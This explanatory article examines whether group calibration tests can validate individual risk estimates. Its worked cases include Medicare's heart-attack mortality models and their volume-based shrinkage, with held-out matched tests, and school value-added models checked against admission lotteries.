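# Can group-level calibration tests validate individual risk estimates from AI systems?

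## Why some predictions can be checked only in groups

A case-level estimate gives the probability of an outcome for a single patient, provider, task or event. For example, a doctor might tell a patient that her risk of dying within a year is 20%, a bank might put a borrower's chance of default at 3%, and a forecaster might give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. Statistical models have produced such estimates for decades, and AI systems now produce a growing share of them. The outcome of a single case rarely shows whether the estimate for it was good.

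If the patient dies, the 20% estimate may still have been right, since one in five people at that risk die. If she lives, it may still have been badly wrong, since most people at a 40% risk also live. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Her outcome does provide a little evidence. If a second doctor had told her 40%, her death would favour that estimate by two to one, and her survival would favour the first doctor's by four to three. This evidence is too weak to settle which estimate was better, and her year cannot be repeated to gather more.

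The figure also depends on which group of patients she is compared with. Perhaps 20% of women her age with her diagnosis die within a year, compared with 12% of those who have also never smoked and 27% of those treated at her hospital. All three frequencies can be correct at once. The group whose frequency is used as the probability for one case is called the reference class, and the data don't determine which class is the proper one. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of Sam, whose life insurer wants to know the chance that he will die in the next twelve months. The insurer can use the death rate among people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking and drinking habits, diet and exercise. Each further characteristic changes the rate, and with enough of them Sam is the only person left in the group. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of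 risk prediction for individuals*, conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. On their account, a model's estimate for a patient is the probability of the event among people who share her values on the variables the model uses.

Even if each patient has a real but hidden risk, outcomes would not reveal it. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a world in which half of all people are certain to have the event and half are certain not to, with no feasible way to tell the two groups apart. An observer with realistic computing power could not distinguish that world's records from those of a world where everyone's chance is 50%.

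### One outcome, too few outcomes, or none

The patient's estimate is hard to check because she has only one outcome, but estimates for many patients can be checked together. If a doctor has told 1,000 people that their risk of dying is 20%, about 200 of them should die, give or take 25, and 300 deaths would show that the doctor's estimates were too low. If the patients have different estimated risks, adding up those probabilities gives the expected number of deaths, which can be compared with the actual number. A group test is a check of this kind on the sum or average of many case-level estimates.

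Forecasters can pool even events that look unique. President Obama described the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's hiding place as "a 55/45 situation" because nobody could say for certain that bin Laden was there. Dawid asks whether the outcome justified the number, and one raid can hardly do that. But the group tests Dawid describes do not require events of the same type. An intelligence service could pool that 55% with its probabilities for events on other subjects and count how many of the events happened.

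A small hospital poses a different problem. Its death rate is a frequency, so its records could in principle be used to check an estimate of that rate, but it treats too few patients. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 15% of Medicare patients who reach hospital alive after a heart attack die within 30 days. (Medicare is the US public insurance programme, mainly for people over 65.) Suppose a hospital admits three such patients a year, and two of the nine it sees in three years die. The chance of exactly two deaths is 26% if the hospital's underlying death rate is 15%, and 27% if it is 30%, so three years of records aren't enough to distinguish an ordinary hospital from one that is twice as deadly.

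Hospitals of roughly this size are common. In 2014, a quarter of the American hospitals that treated any older heart-attack patients treated eight or fewer, according to *Twenty-Year Trends in Outcomes for Older Adults With Acute Myocardial Infarction*. When Medicare publishes hospital death rates, it places hospitals with fewer than 25 eligible cases in a separate category for those with too few cases to judge reliably, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *Public Reporting Preview Help Guide* (2026). For heart attacks, it counts cases over 36 months.

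Pooling works here too, since 500 hospitals of this size have 4,500 patients between them instead of nine. If the death rate across them is 15%, about 675 patients will die, give or take 50. If it is 17%, the expected number is 765, so the two rates are easy to tell apart. But we can learn almost nothing from the pooled figures about which of the 500 hospitals are the bad ones.

Some outcomes can't be observed because people act on the prediction. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 20% chance of cardiac arrest overnight if nobody intervenes. The nurses respond, and no arrest occurs. There is no way to know what would have happened without their response. Grouping such cases doesn't solve the problem. If 1,000 of these estimates imply 200 arrests and only 50 occur, either the model overestimated the risk or the staff prevented 150 arrests, and the count can't distinguish between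 these explanations. More cases wouldn't help unless the staff didn't respond to some of them.

Risk estimates for rare disasters that have not happened yet are hard to check for a related reason. Say an engineer puts the chance of catastrophic failure at 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and 400 plants then run for ten years without one. If the engineer is right, the chance of seeing no failures is 67%. If the true risk is three times higher, the chance is still 30%. With enough plants and enough decades, this would eventually become a shortage of data that pooling can fix, as with the small hospital. Pooling can't help with a disaster that has no comparable units and no past instances.

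A group test compares predictions with observed outcomes. In principle, it can check estimates that are hard to check individually because there is only one outcome or a thin record, but it can't check estimates of outcomes that nobody observes.

### Testing on data the model has not seen

A group test means little if it uses the same data the model was fitted to. Common fitting methods make the average prediction match the average outcome in those data. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues point out in *Calibration* (2019) that comparing the two averages on the same data is therefore pointless, because they will match whatever the model's faults. Flexible models also tend to overfit, which means they fit chance patterns that don't recur in new data. For new patients, an overfitted model's high risk estimates are too high and its low ones too low.

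Testers therefore evaluate a model on data that played no part in building it, which medical statisticians call external validation. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) recommend applying the model exactly as specified, without refitting, to people like those for whom doctors will use it. They recommend this for both AI models and older regression formulas.

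The comparison of expected with actual deaths is also used in provider profiling, which means estimating the quality of each hospital, doctor, school or teacher from the outcomes of the people they serve. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (Normand and Shahian, 2007) describes the usual method for heart surgery. A model estimates each patient's probability of death from how ill the patient was beforehand. The profiler adds up these probabilities for one hospital and divides the hospital's actual deaths by the sum. A hospital with 15 deaths and 12 expected deaths has a ratio of 1.25. If 2% of such patients die statewide, the hospital's "risk-standardized" death rate is 1.25 times 2%, or 2.5%. Adjusting for illness matters a good deal. When the US government first published hospital death rates, in 1986, a hospice was among the institutions with high rates, and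 critics complained that the government had not properly allowed for the severity of patients' conditions.

A profiler and a tester both compare a hospital's actual deaths with the number a model expects. The profiler trusts the model and attributes any gap to the hospital, while the tester attributes it to the model. One hospital's figures are not enough to tell which is right. But once a model includes an estimate of each hospital's own quality, its predictions for that hospital's patients should be accurate, so a gap that persists across hundreds of similar hospitals is evidence against the model. George and colleagues used this principle to test Medicare's heart-attack death rates.

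### A calibration table

The property that these tests look for is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases given 20%, about 20% have the outcome. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the formal version. Let x stand for what the model has to go on in a case, p(x) for the probability it gives, and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it ever gives,

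E[y | p(x) = v] = v

or in words, if the average outcome among the cases given v is v.

Real models seldom give many people exactly the same risk estimate, so testers group people with similar estimates. The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate a test on 1,000 patients whose data the model's builders never used. The testers compute a risk of death for each patient, sort the patients from lowest to highest risk, and divide them into ten groups of 100. The expected deaths in a group are the sum of its members' estimated risks. Because each group has 100 patients, this sum also equals the group's average risk in per cent.

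| Group, by stated risk | Deaths expected | Deaths observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 | +3 |
| 6 | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| 7 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 8 | 21 | 19 | −2 |
| 9 | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| 10 (highest) | 45 | 33 | −12 |
| All patients | 150 | 150 | 0 |

The model's estimates are too extreme, as an overfitted model's usually are. If the stated risks were right, chance alone would put the deaths in the highest group somewhere between 35 and 55, but there were 33. In the lowest group, six or more deaths would occur by chance less than one time in fifty. Someone who looked only at the last row would pass the model, because its predictions are too low at the bottom and too high at the top, and these errors cancel to give a perfect match.

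Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four grades of calibration, and this model meets only the lowest. Mean calibration requires the predicted and observed totals to agree. Weak calibration also requires that the estimates be neither too extreme nor too mild on average. Moderate calibration requires agreement at each level of stated risk, which the ten rows examine. Strong calibration would require the right frequency for every possible combination of patient characteristics, and they call it utopian.

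A similar pattern appears in real data. Riley and colleagues took a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients, and applied it to 38,642 others from the same data set. There were 1.01 times as many deaths as the model predicted. The model was well calibrated for stated risks up to 15%, but its estimates were too high above 20%.

Using ten groups is a crude convention. A group that averages 45% may contain patients at 35% and patients at 70%, and its row would not reveal offsetting errors in the two sets of estimates. Riley and colleagues add that a researcher can change the number of groups until the table suggests good calibration. They recommend fitting a smooth curve of observed against stated risk to all the individual patients, with grouped points as a supplement at most.

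### Ranking cases is a separate skill

The model in the table gives poor risk estimates but sorts patients rather well, since deaths rise at every step from the lowest group to the highest. This ability to rank risky cases above safe ones is called discrimination. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

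Two models can have similar discrimination but different calibration, and the difference can change who gets treated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that tested two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on two million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and the NICE Framingham model 0.776, so they ranked patients about equally well. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

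The opposite failure, where predictions are calibrated but uninformative, is easier to overlook. Assigning each of the 1,000 patients in the table a risk of 15%, the overall death rate, gives perfect calibration but doesn't help decide whom to treat. Dawid gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every evening, while another announces 0% or 100% and is always right. Over a year, both match the total number of rainy days and pass the stricter check on each stated value. Counting rainy days among only the odd-numbered days would expose the first forecaster, but the tester would have to think of checking those days separately.

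According to Dawid, correct totals justify "some limited confidence" in the individual forecasts, and only after the forecaster has passed a suitable battery of tests. The same question arises for an AI system that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, or its own chance of having completed a task correctly, because people rely on such estimates one at a time. Errors can cancel, so a model that estimates the risk ten percentage points too high for half its patients and ten points too low for the other half gets the total exactly right. People can also game the figures, improving them without improving any estimate. Gaming dates back at least to the time of Florence Nightingale. Normand and Shahian recount that she noticed some hospitals discharging dying patients so that the deaths occurred in another institution.

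## Tests on held-out records: Medicare's hospital death rates

In 2007 Medicare introduced a new statistical model for Hospital Compare, a website where patients could look up estimated heart-attack death rates at nearby hospitals. A small hospital has too few patients for its estimate to be tested alone, so George and colleagues checked the estimates for hundreds of small hospitals together, using six months of records not used to fit the model. As a group, the estimates were far too low.

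### How the model estimates one hospital's rate

Medicare's model builds each patient's probability of dying within 30 days, p, from two parts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = hospital effect + patient factors

The left-hand side is the log-odds, a rescaling of the probability p that keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the two parts add up to. The patient factors are a weighted sum of characteristics such as age, diabetes and earlier heart attacks, with the same weights at every hospital. The hospital effect is a single number for each hospital, higher where more patients die than their condition would suggest. The model assumes all hospital effects come from one normal distribution, a bell curve with one mean and one spread for the whole country. It does not use a hospital's size, staff or equipment.

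For small hospitals, the bell curve largely determines the estimate. A hospital that has treated one heart-attack patient has a raw death rate of either 0% or 100%, and neither figure is much use to the next patient. The model therefore pulls each hospital's rate toward the national average, and pulls harder when the hospital has fewer patients. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Silber (2019), in *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public*, describes the result as approximately a weighted average:

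P = λO + (1 − λ)E

Here O is the hospital's actual death rate, E is the rate expected for its patients at a typical hospital, and P is the stabilized estimate. Silber, who co-wrote the George study, and his colleagues calculated the weights from Medicare's data. The weight λ was about 0.05 for the smallest fifth of hospitals and generally below 0.5 even for very large ones.

Suppose a small hospital's patients would have a 20% death rate at a typical hospital, so E is 20%. If 40% of them die, P is 21%, and if none die, P is 19%. Medicare publishes P divided by E, multiplied by the national death rate of about 15%. Its website would show 15.75% in the first case and 14.25% in the second, so the hospital looks average either way.

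George and colleagues ask whether this average risk at small hospitals is a discovery or an assumption, and answer that "it is a mistake." Earlier research had usually found higher death rates at hospitals that treat few patients, even after adjusting for how ill the patients were. One such study, *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions* (Ross, Normand and Wang, 2010), covered 734,972 heart-attack admissions at 4,128 hospitals. Normand had helped develop Medicare's model, so the finding did not come only from the model's critics.

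Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) had already run a group test on Medicare's model, using claims for 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. At low-volume hospitals, the average death rate estimated by the model was significantly lower than the observed rate. According to Silber's later summary, the risk of death was 50% higher at the smallest fifth of hospitals than at the largest fifth, but the model made both groups look average.

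George and colleagues note that the pattern is clear even in the data used to fit the model. Fitting makes predicted deaths match actual deaths overall, but not necessarily within groups that the model has no term for. Once a modeller adds a term for volume, predicted and actual deaths will roughly match for both small and large hospitals in the fitting data, whether or not the model predicts well. A fair test of the revised models therefore needed new patients.

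### Changing the target of the shrinkage

The revised models keep the basic formula but let the centre of the bell curve differ between hospitals. In the simplest version, which I will call nothing more elaborate than the linear model, the expected hospital effect is a straight-line function of the logarithm of volume, where volume means the number of Medicare heart-attack patients over three years:

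expected hospital effect = γ₀ + γ₁ × log(volume + 1)

The estimated slope, γ₁, is −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096. A patient with a 15% risk of death at a typical hospital with a volume of 1,000 would have a risk of about 22% at a typical hospital with a volume of 10. Medicare's original model is the special case in which the slope is zero, so fitting the linear model could have reproduced it. The linear model still shrinks a small hospital's estimate heavily, but toward the rate for hospitals of its size.

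The spline model replaces the straight line with a flexible curve and lets the spread of hospital effects vary with volume. The full model adds nurses and medical residents per bed, and whether the hospital can perform procedures to open or bypass blocked arteries. It also lets the effect of volume depend on the patient's age, so the best hospital for a 68-year-old may not be the best for a 90-year-old.

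George and colleagues point out that strong shrinkage toward the wrong target can make estimates much worse. They also note that Stein's paradox, the theorem partly responsible for shrinkage's reputation as harmless, applies to a very special situation. The theorem seems to show that shrinking three or more estimates together never makes them worse overall.

### Predicting the result of a separate study

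The records covered 377,615 heart-attack cases from July 2009 to December 2011. George and colleagues fitted all four models to the first two years and kept the last six months for testing. They ran an ordinary study of small and large hospitals on the held-out patients, without using the models' predictions of each hospital's performance, and then checked which models could predict its result.

They first picked out the 747 hospitals with the lowest volume, a fifth of the total. Each had treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years, and together they treated 1,302 in the six test months, an average of fewer than two each. The comparison group came from the 753 busiest hospitals, each with at least 467 patients in three years.

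A direct comparison would have been unfair because the low-volume hospitals had older and sicker patients. Their average age was 84, compared with 78 at the high-volume hospitals, and 22% had dementia, versus 12%. So the researchers matched each low-volume patient to five similar patients at high-volume hospitals, 6,510 in all. They matched on medical history, a score for how likely such a patient was to be at a low-volume hospital, and a risk score estimated from the earlier two years. After matching, the average ages were 84.3 and 84.2, and the groups were close on every other characteristic measured.

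At the low-volume hospitals, 28.3% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 19.8% of the matched patients. The death rate among all 50,278 patients at the high-volume hospitals was 12.4%, so matching removed nearly half of the raw gap.

The researchers then averaged each model's predictions for the same patients. Without individual predictions, a patient would have to rely on general advice, such as choosing a busy hospital. Individual predictions might improve on that advice, but if the advice is correct on average, the average prediction should be consistent with it.

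| Death rate within 30 days (%) | Low-volume hospitals | Matched patients, high-volume hospitals | Difference | All patients, high-volume hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.34 | 19.82 | 8.52 | 12.36 |
| Original model | 23.11 | 21.58 | 1.53 | 12.73 |
| Linear model | 28.42 | 20.69 | 7.73 | 12.33 |
| Spline model | 29.65 | 20.81 | 8.84 | 12.39 |
| Full model | 29.61 | 21.03 | 8.58 | 12.40 |

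The published comparison has no standard errors, but the binomial formula gives rough ones of 1.25 percentage points for the low-volume rate and 0.49 for the matched rate. These ignore the clustering of patients within hospitals, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. The original model implies 301 deaths at the low-volume hospitals, but 369 patients died. The difference is about 4 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. At a single hospital with 23 patients, the standard error would be 9.4 points, so the same gap of 5.2 points would be only about 0.6 standard errors, too small to detect.

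All three revised models predict the death rate at low-volume hospitals to within about one standard error. They are less accurate for the matched patients at busy hospitals, where all three predictions are too high, the linear model's by 1.8 standard errors and the full model's by about 2.4.

The full model's errors also cancel in two places. Its prediction for all patients at high-volume hospitals is almost exactly right, but it implies about 80 deaths too many among the 6,510 matched patients and about 60 too few among the other 43,768. Its predicted difference between low-volume and high-volume hospitals, 8.58 points, is also almost exactly right, because the two rates used to calculate it are too high by similar amounts, each more than a point. A tester who checked only this difference would choose the full model, even though the linear model predicts the low-volume rate better.

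George and colleagues also compared the models by predictive Bayes factors, which are ratios of the probabilities that two models gave to all the held-out outcomes together. The linear model beat the original by a factor of e^27.54, or about 900 billion, and the full model beat the linear model by a further factor of more than 30,000. Ratios this large can come from tiny improvements over many patients. If admissions were steady, the six test months contained about 75,000 patients, and the full model gave each patient's actual outcome a probability only about 0.05% higher than the original did, on average. The linear model had the smallest Bayes factor of the three revisions, but it came closest to the death rate at low-volume hospitals.

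A second test shows that passing can mean little when the group is small. George and colleagues took 816 patients treated at the ten hospitals that *US News and World Report* ranked highest for heart care, and matched them to patients elsewhere. The death rate was about 2.0 percentage points lower at the top ten hospitals, and the full model predicted a difference of 1.7 points. All the models, including the original, predicted some advantage. But with so few patients, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.4 points, so even a model that predicted no advantage would have missed by only about 1.5 standard errors.

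### Which small hospitals deserve the label?

Before classifying hospitals, George and colleagues changed how the model's estimates are converted into published rates. Medicare divides a hospital's rate by the rate expected at an average hospital, then multiplies by the national rate across patients. But most patients don't go to an average hospital. Suppose a country has identical patients and three hospitals, two that treat 10 patients each and have a 30% death rate, and one that treats 980 and has a 14% death rate. The average is 24.7% across hospitals but 14.3% across patients, so Medicare's method turns the small hospitals' 30% into 17.4% and the large hospital's 14% into 8.1%. George and colleagues found that this method understated death rates under all their models. They prefer to estimate the death rate if every patient in the country went to a given hospital, which gives the correct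 30% and 14% in this example.

They then labelled a hospital "high mortality" if its entire 95% interval lay above the national rate of 15%, and "low mortality" if the interval lay entirely below it. Under the original model, 30 hospitals were high, 33 were low and the other 4,333 were average. Under the full model, 1,028 were high. (The classification covers 4,396 hospitals, while the paper's description of the data gives 4,289.)

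Most of the change came from small hospitals. The original model rated all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume as average. The full model rated 906 of them high and the other 210 average. Among the busiest quarter of hospitals, the number rated high fell from 20 to 4.

The matched test supports the claim that small hospitals have a high death rate as a group, but it can't show which of the 906 actually have one. If half of the low-volume patients had gone to hospitals with a 20% death rate, about as good as the busy ones, and half to hospitals with a 37% rate, the total would have been much the same. A model that assigned every one of those hospitals about 28% would still have passed. Researchers could count the mislabeled hospitals directly only in a simulation, where they set each hospital's true rate.

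George and colleagues acknowledge that a good small hospital may be unable to overcome the poor results of others its size and get the ranking it deserves. Their partial remedy is to publish an uncertainty interval with each estimate, so readers can see when a small hospital might plausibly be excellent. But the interval's width depends on the model's assumption about how much small hospitals differ from one another, and the matched test checks only their average. George and colleagues also suggest looking for characteristics that distinguish the better small hospitals from the rest, since these might eventually matter more than volume.

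### The case for and against using volume

Medicare had asked for outside advice on these questions several years earlier. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) is the report of a committee of six statisticians appointed by the main North American statistical societies. The committee judged Medicare's approach effective and defended shrinkage as a way to stabilize noisy rates. Its top priorities included evaluating shrinkage targets that depend on hospital attributes. Such targets were already standard in assessing other kinds of facility.

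The committee was more hesitant about volume itself. High volume may improve a hospital's care through practice, but it may also result partly from the quality being measured, as when a good reputation attracts patients. Low volume can also be a sign of inadequate adjustment for patients' illness, in which case the model would penalize small hospitals for having sicker patients. The committee therefore gave priority to other attributes, though it thought volume from earlier years would probably not be a problem. George and colleagues later tried a model that replaced volume with just the number of beds each hospital had in 2008, which the death rates under study could not have influenced. It still beat the original model by a Bayes factor of e^19.03, or more than 180 million.

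Everyone in this debate agrees that hospital attributes, such as volume, should stay out of the expected rate, E. If E included volume, Medicare would compare small hospitals with other small hospitals, and one with a high death rate could still have a ratio of 1. They disagree about whether volume should help stabilize the hospital's own rate, P.

The answer depends partly on how the number is used. Ash and colleagues distinguish between profiling a hospital against a national standard and helping a patient choose where to go. They imagine one hospital with low-risk patients and a 6% death rate, and another with very sick patients and a 16% rate. If each hospital's rate is exactly what was expected for its patients, both score 1.0, but a particular patient can't tell from the scores which hospital would be better for her. Medicare itself warned against comparing hospitals with these figures,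 and the committee called the name Hospital Compare "unfortunate".

The argument for using volume is strong when a patient is choosing a hospital, because volume makes the predictions more accurate on average, but it is harder for a hospital to accept, because its published rate would depend heavily on how other hospitals performed. Silber expects Medicare to object that the change would punish the few excellent small hospitals, and replies that the present method reports small hospitals as average however good or bad they are. He suggests the website could say that a hospital is too small for a stable estimate, but that very similar hospitals performed poorly, with a ratio of, say, 1.3. This wording states the reference class and doesn't present the group's rate as a finding about the hospital.

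### What Medicare does now

Silber reported in 2019 that the model had changed little in a decade. Medicare officials were not available to comment on the George study, according to Health Data Management's *Study contends Hospital Compare errs on mortality rates at some facilities*. In an earlier statement about its star ratings, the agency said it had designed the method to include as many hospitals as possible and would keep re-evaluating it.

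The latest rule changes don't address the criticism either. Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026) lists revisions to the measure of stroke deaths. Medicare is adding patients in Medicare Advantage (the private alternative to traditional Medicare), shortening the measurement period from three years to two, and using more detailed diagnosis codes to adjust for illness. None of the listed changes shrinks a hospital's estimate toward that of similar hospitals. The list doesn't cover the heart-attack death rate, so it is only indirect evidence about that model.

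Medicare puts hospitals with fewer than 25 cases in a separate category. This limits the harm, since all 747 low-volume hospitals in the matched test had 23 patients or fewer and so would fall into that category. The practical question is therefore how well the model works for hospitals just above the cutoff.

Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings By Focusing On The Association*, looked at this for a different treatment, the replacement of a heart valve, with 115,084 patients at 1,166 hospitals. They compared the ratio of observed to expected deaths in each volume group with the typical ratio under Medicare's method:

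| Number of cases | Observed ratio for the group | Median hospital's ratio under Medicare's method |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| 25–49 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 50–124 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

When the researchers let the shrinkage target depend on volume, the median ratios no longer differed significantly from the observed ones. This is weaker evidence for the revised model than the Medicare heart-attack test, because they fitted and checked the models on the same patients. But the comparison shows how an ordinary calibration check can miss the fault. Both models had an AUC of 0.80 and looked well calibrated when the researchers sorted all patients into ten groups by predicted risk. The difference appeared only when they plotted each volume group separately.

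Glance and colleagues also converted the estimates into star ratings. The two methods gave different ratings to 29% of hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, but to only about 9% to 11% of hospitals in the groups with more cases. The researchers conclude that Medicare's method doesn't distort the star ratings of hospitals above the cutoff. That conclusion doesn't extend to the death rates themselves. In the group with 25 to 49 cases, deaths were 37% above expectation, while Medicare's method made the median hospital look slightly better than average.

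### Would the patient have done better elsewhere?

Even a perfectly calibrated model might mislead a patient who is choosing a hospital. The matched test checks whether the model predicts what happened to the patients each hospital actually treated, but she wants to know what would happen to her at each one. George and colleagues warn that the model and the matched study could agree and both be wrong about that, because neither can adjust for a characteristic that the records lack.

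The risk is real because both rely on Medicare's billing records. Ash and colleagues note that these records generally fail to capture how sick patients are, and that hospitals differ in how thoroughly they record diagnoses. If small hospitals tended to transfer their stronger patients to larger ones in a way the billing codes don't show, the patients who stayed would die more often even with equally good care. A model with a term for volume would predict those deaths correctly and pass the group test, but moving one of these patients to a busy hospital would not lower her risk by the predicted 8.6 points.

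Adding more held-out patients would not solve this, because they would have reached their hospitals in the same way. A test of the causal claim needs patients to change hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. *Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?* (Chandra, Dalton and Staiger, 2023) uses hospital closures. If the causal claim is right, when a poorly rated hospital closes and its patients have to go elsewhere, their outcomes should improve by as much as the ratings predict.

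## Tests by random assignment: schools, teachers and ambulances

Lotteries separate a provider's effect from the kind of people it attracts more cleanly than closures do, because chance alone decides who gets a place. Many American cities hold lotteries for places at popular public schools, and economists have used the results to check statistical estimates of how much each school raises its students' test scores.

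As with hospitals, held-out records can't fully check such estimates, because next year's students choose their schools in the same way. If a school is rated highly because its students' parents help with homework, which the district doesn't record, the prediction will continue to look accurate as similar families enroll. But the winners and losers of an admissions lottery have equally helpful parents on average, so the winners at such a school will gain less than the model predicts.

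### How a value-added model rates a school

The estimates come from value-added models, the educational counterpart of hospital profiling. A value-added model adjusts students' test scores for their backgrounds and earlier scores, and attributes the remaining differences between schools to the schools themselves:

test score = school effect + student factors + unexplained part

The estimated school effects are correct only if the unexplained part is the same, on average, at every school. If one school's students are abler than their records suggest, its estimated effect is its true effect plus a bias. Low estimates can lead to school closures and teacher dismissals.

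*Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2017) tested these models on 27,864 sixth graders at 51 Boston schools. Sixth grade is the first year of middle school there, so most families have to choose a school. Of these students, 8,718 had taken part in lotteries at 28 schools: 16 traditional public schools, 7 pilot schools (district schools with more control over budgets and curriculum) and 5 charter schools (publicly funded schools that run themselves).

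The researchers tested two common kinds of value-added model. The lagged-score model controls for fifth-grade scores in maths and English and characteristics such as race, sex, eligibility for subsidized lunch, special education and absences. The gains model analyses the change in each student's score since fifth grade, with the same background controls. Controlling for student differences reduces the spread of estimated school effects from 0.5 to about 0.2 standard deviations of student test scores in both models.

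Winning a lottery doesn't fully determine which school a child attends, because some winners decline their place and some losers get in later. Suppose winning raises the chance of attending school A by 60 percentage points, and the model rates A 0.3 standard deviations above the schools that losers attend instead. The model then predicts that winners will score 0.18 standard deviations higher than losers, on average. Angrist and colleagues compared such predictions with the actual gap between winners and losers who applied to the same school in the same year with the same admission priority. They found later scores for only 81% of applicants, and for a slightly larger share of winners than losers, but the winners and losers they found had similar backgrounds and earlier scores.

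### Right on average, wrong for individual schools

The forecast coefficient, φ, usually summarizes such a comparison. It is the average change in real outcomes for each unit of change the model predicted. A coefficient of 1 means the predictions are correct on average, and 0.5 means students gain only half as much as the model predicts.

Errors can cancel in this average. Suppose a model predicts a gain of 0.20 from winning either of two equally informative lotteries, but winners gain 0.35 at one school and 0.05 at the other. The forecast coefficient is 1, even though both predictions are off by 0.15.

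Angrist and colleagues therefore also checked every lottery separately. For each one, let p be the predicted effect of winning, a the actual effect, and s the standard error of the actual effect. Their omnibus statistic is, in essence, the sum of the squared misses, with each miss measured in standard errors. If the sampling errors of the lotteries are independent, it splits into two parts:

Σ [(a − p) / s]² = [(φ − 1) / SE(φ)]² + Σ [(a − φp) / s]²

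The first part on the right is large when the predictions are wrong on average. The second is large when different lotteries imply different coefficients, so that multiplying every prediction by the same φ still leaves errors too large to be explained by chance. A test based on the second part is called an overidentification test. In the two-school example, with a standard error of 0.05 for each lottery, the first part is 0 and the second is 18, when chance alone would produce about 1. Earlier tests of value-added models used only the forecast coefficient.

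The table gives the Boston results for sixth-grade maths. Each p-value is the probability, if the model were correct, of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed.

| Model and lotteries | Forecast coefficient (standard error) | p-value: coefficient equals 1 | p-value: same coefficient for every lottery | p-value: omnibus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagged score, all 28 | 0.86 (0.08) | 0.07 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |
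| Gains, all 28 | 0.95 (0.08) | 0.55 | 0.006 | under 0.001 |
| Lagged score, 23 without charters | 0.55 (0.16) | 0.006 | 0.043 | under 0.001 |
| Gains, 23 without charters | 0.68 (0.19) | 0.095 | 0.052 | 0.010 |

The effects of individual lotteries differ from the gains model's predictions by more than chance allows. The omnibus statistic is 72, compared with about 28 expected by chance, and the error in the average can account for less than 1 of the difference. A tester who looked only at the forecast coefficient would still pass the model, because 0.95 is well within one standard error of 1.

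The good average also depends heavily on charter schools. Boston's charter schools raise scores by about 0.4 standard deviations more than its traditional schools, and the value-added models estimate this large gap about correctly. Without the charter lotteries, the gains model's coefficient drops to 0.68. That figure is imprecise, but the omnibus test still rejects the model. A parent choosing between two district schools therefore has less reason to trust the estimates than the overall coefficient suggests.

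*Interpreting Tests of School VAM Validity* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2016) applied the same tests to school lotteries in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, and found the same pattern as in Boston. The forecast coefficient was close to 1, but the omnibus test rejected the model (p = 0.02).

### Could both numbers be right?

The lottery results and the value-added estimates might differ without either being wrong if a school suits some children better than others. A lottery measures the school's effect on the applicants who attend because they won, while a value-added model averages over everyone enrolled.

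Angrist and colleagues looked for signs of this by letting each school's effect vary by year and by students' characteristics, including earlier scores and special education. They also re-estimated the models using only lottery applicants. The omnibus test rejected every version, although the evidence was weakest (p = 0.041) for the gains model estimated on lottery applicants alone with the most detailed student groups. Finally, they compared the school effects predicted for applicants whose attendance depended on winning the lottery with those for applicants who would have enrolled, or stayed away, regardless, and found no significant differences.

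These checks make bias the more likely explanation, but they cover only recorded differences between children. Two children with identical records may still benefit differently from the same school.

### Flawed estimates can still improve decisions

To find out how large the biases were, Angrist and colleagues fitted another model that estimates how true school effects and biases vary together. For the gains model, the standard deviation was 0.22 for the true effects and 0.17 for the biases, so the biases were about three-quarters as large as the differences the model was supposed to measure. The gains model also tended to overrate weak schools and underrate strong ones.

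Even so, the estimates were useful. The researchers simulated a district that closes its lowest-ranked school and sends the students to an average school in the district. When the gains model ranked the schools, the students' scores rose by 0.24 standard deviations on average. They would have risen by 0.37 if the ranking had reflected true school quality perfectly, and by only 0.06 if it had used raw test scores. The school at the bottom of the value-added ranking is probably well below average, though it may not be the worst in the district.

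The gain from using the value-added ranking varied around its average with a standard deviation of 0.15 across the simulations, so a district could occasionally close a school and gain nothing. The simulations leave out the disruption of changing schools and the effect of new classmates.

Lotteries can improve the estimates as well as test them. Angrist and colleagues combined the lottery estimate of a school's effect, which is unbiased but noisy, with the conventional estimate, which is precise but biased. In the simplest case, their hybrid estimate is a weighted average of the lottery estimate, the conventional estimate minus its average bias, and the average for all schools. The lottery estimate gets more weight when it is more precise. This is a form of shrinkage that accounts for bias as well as small samples.

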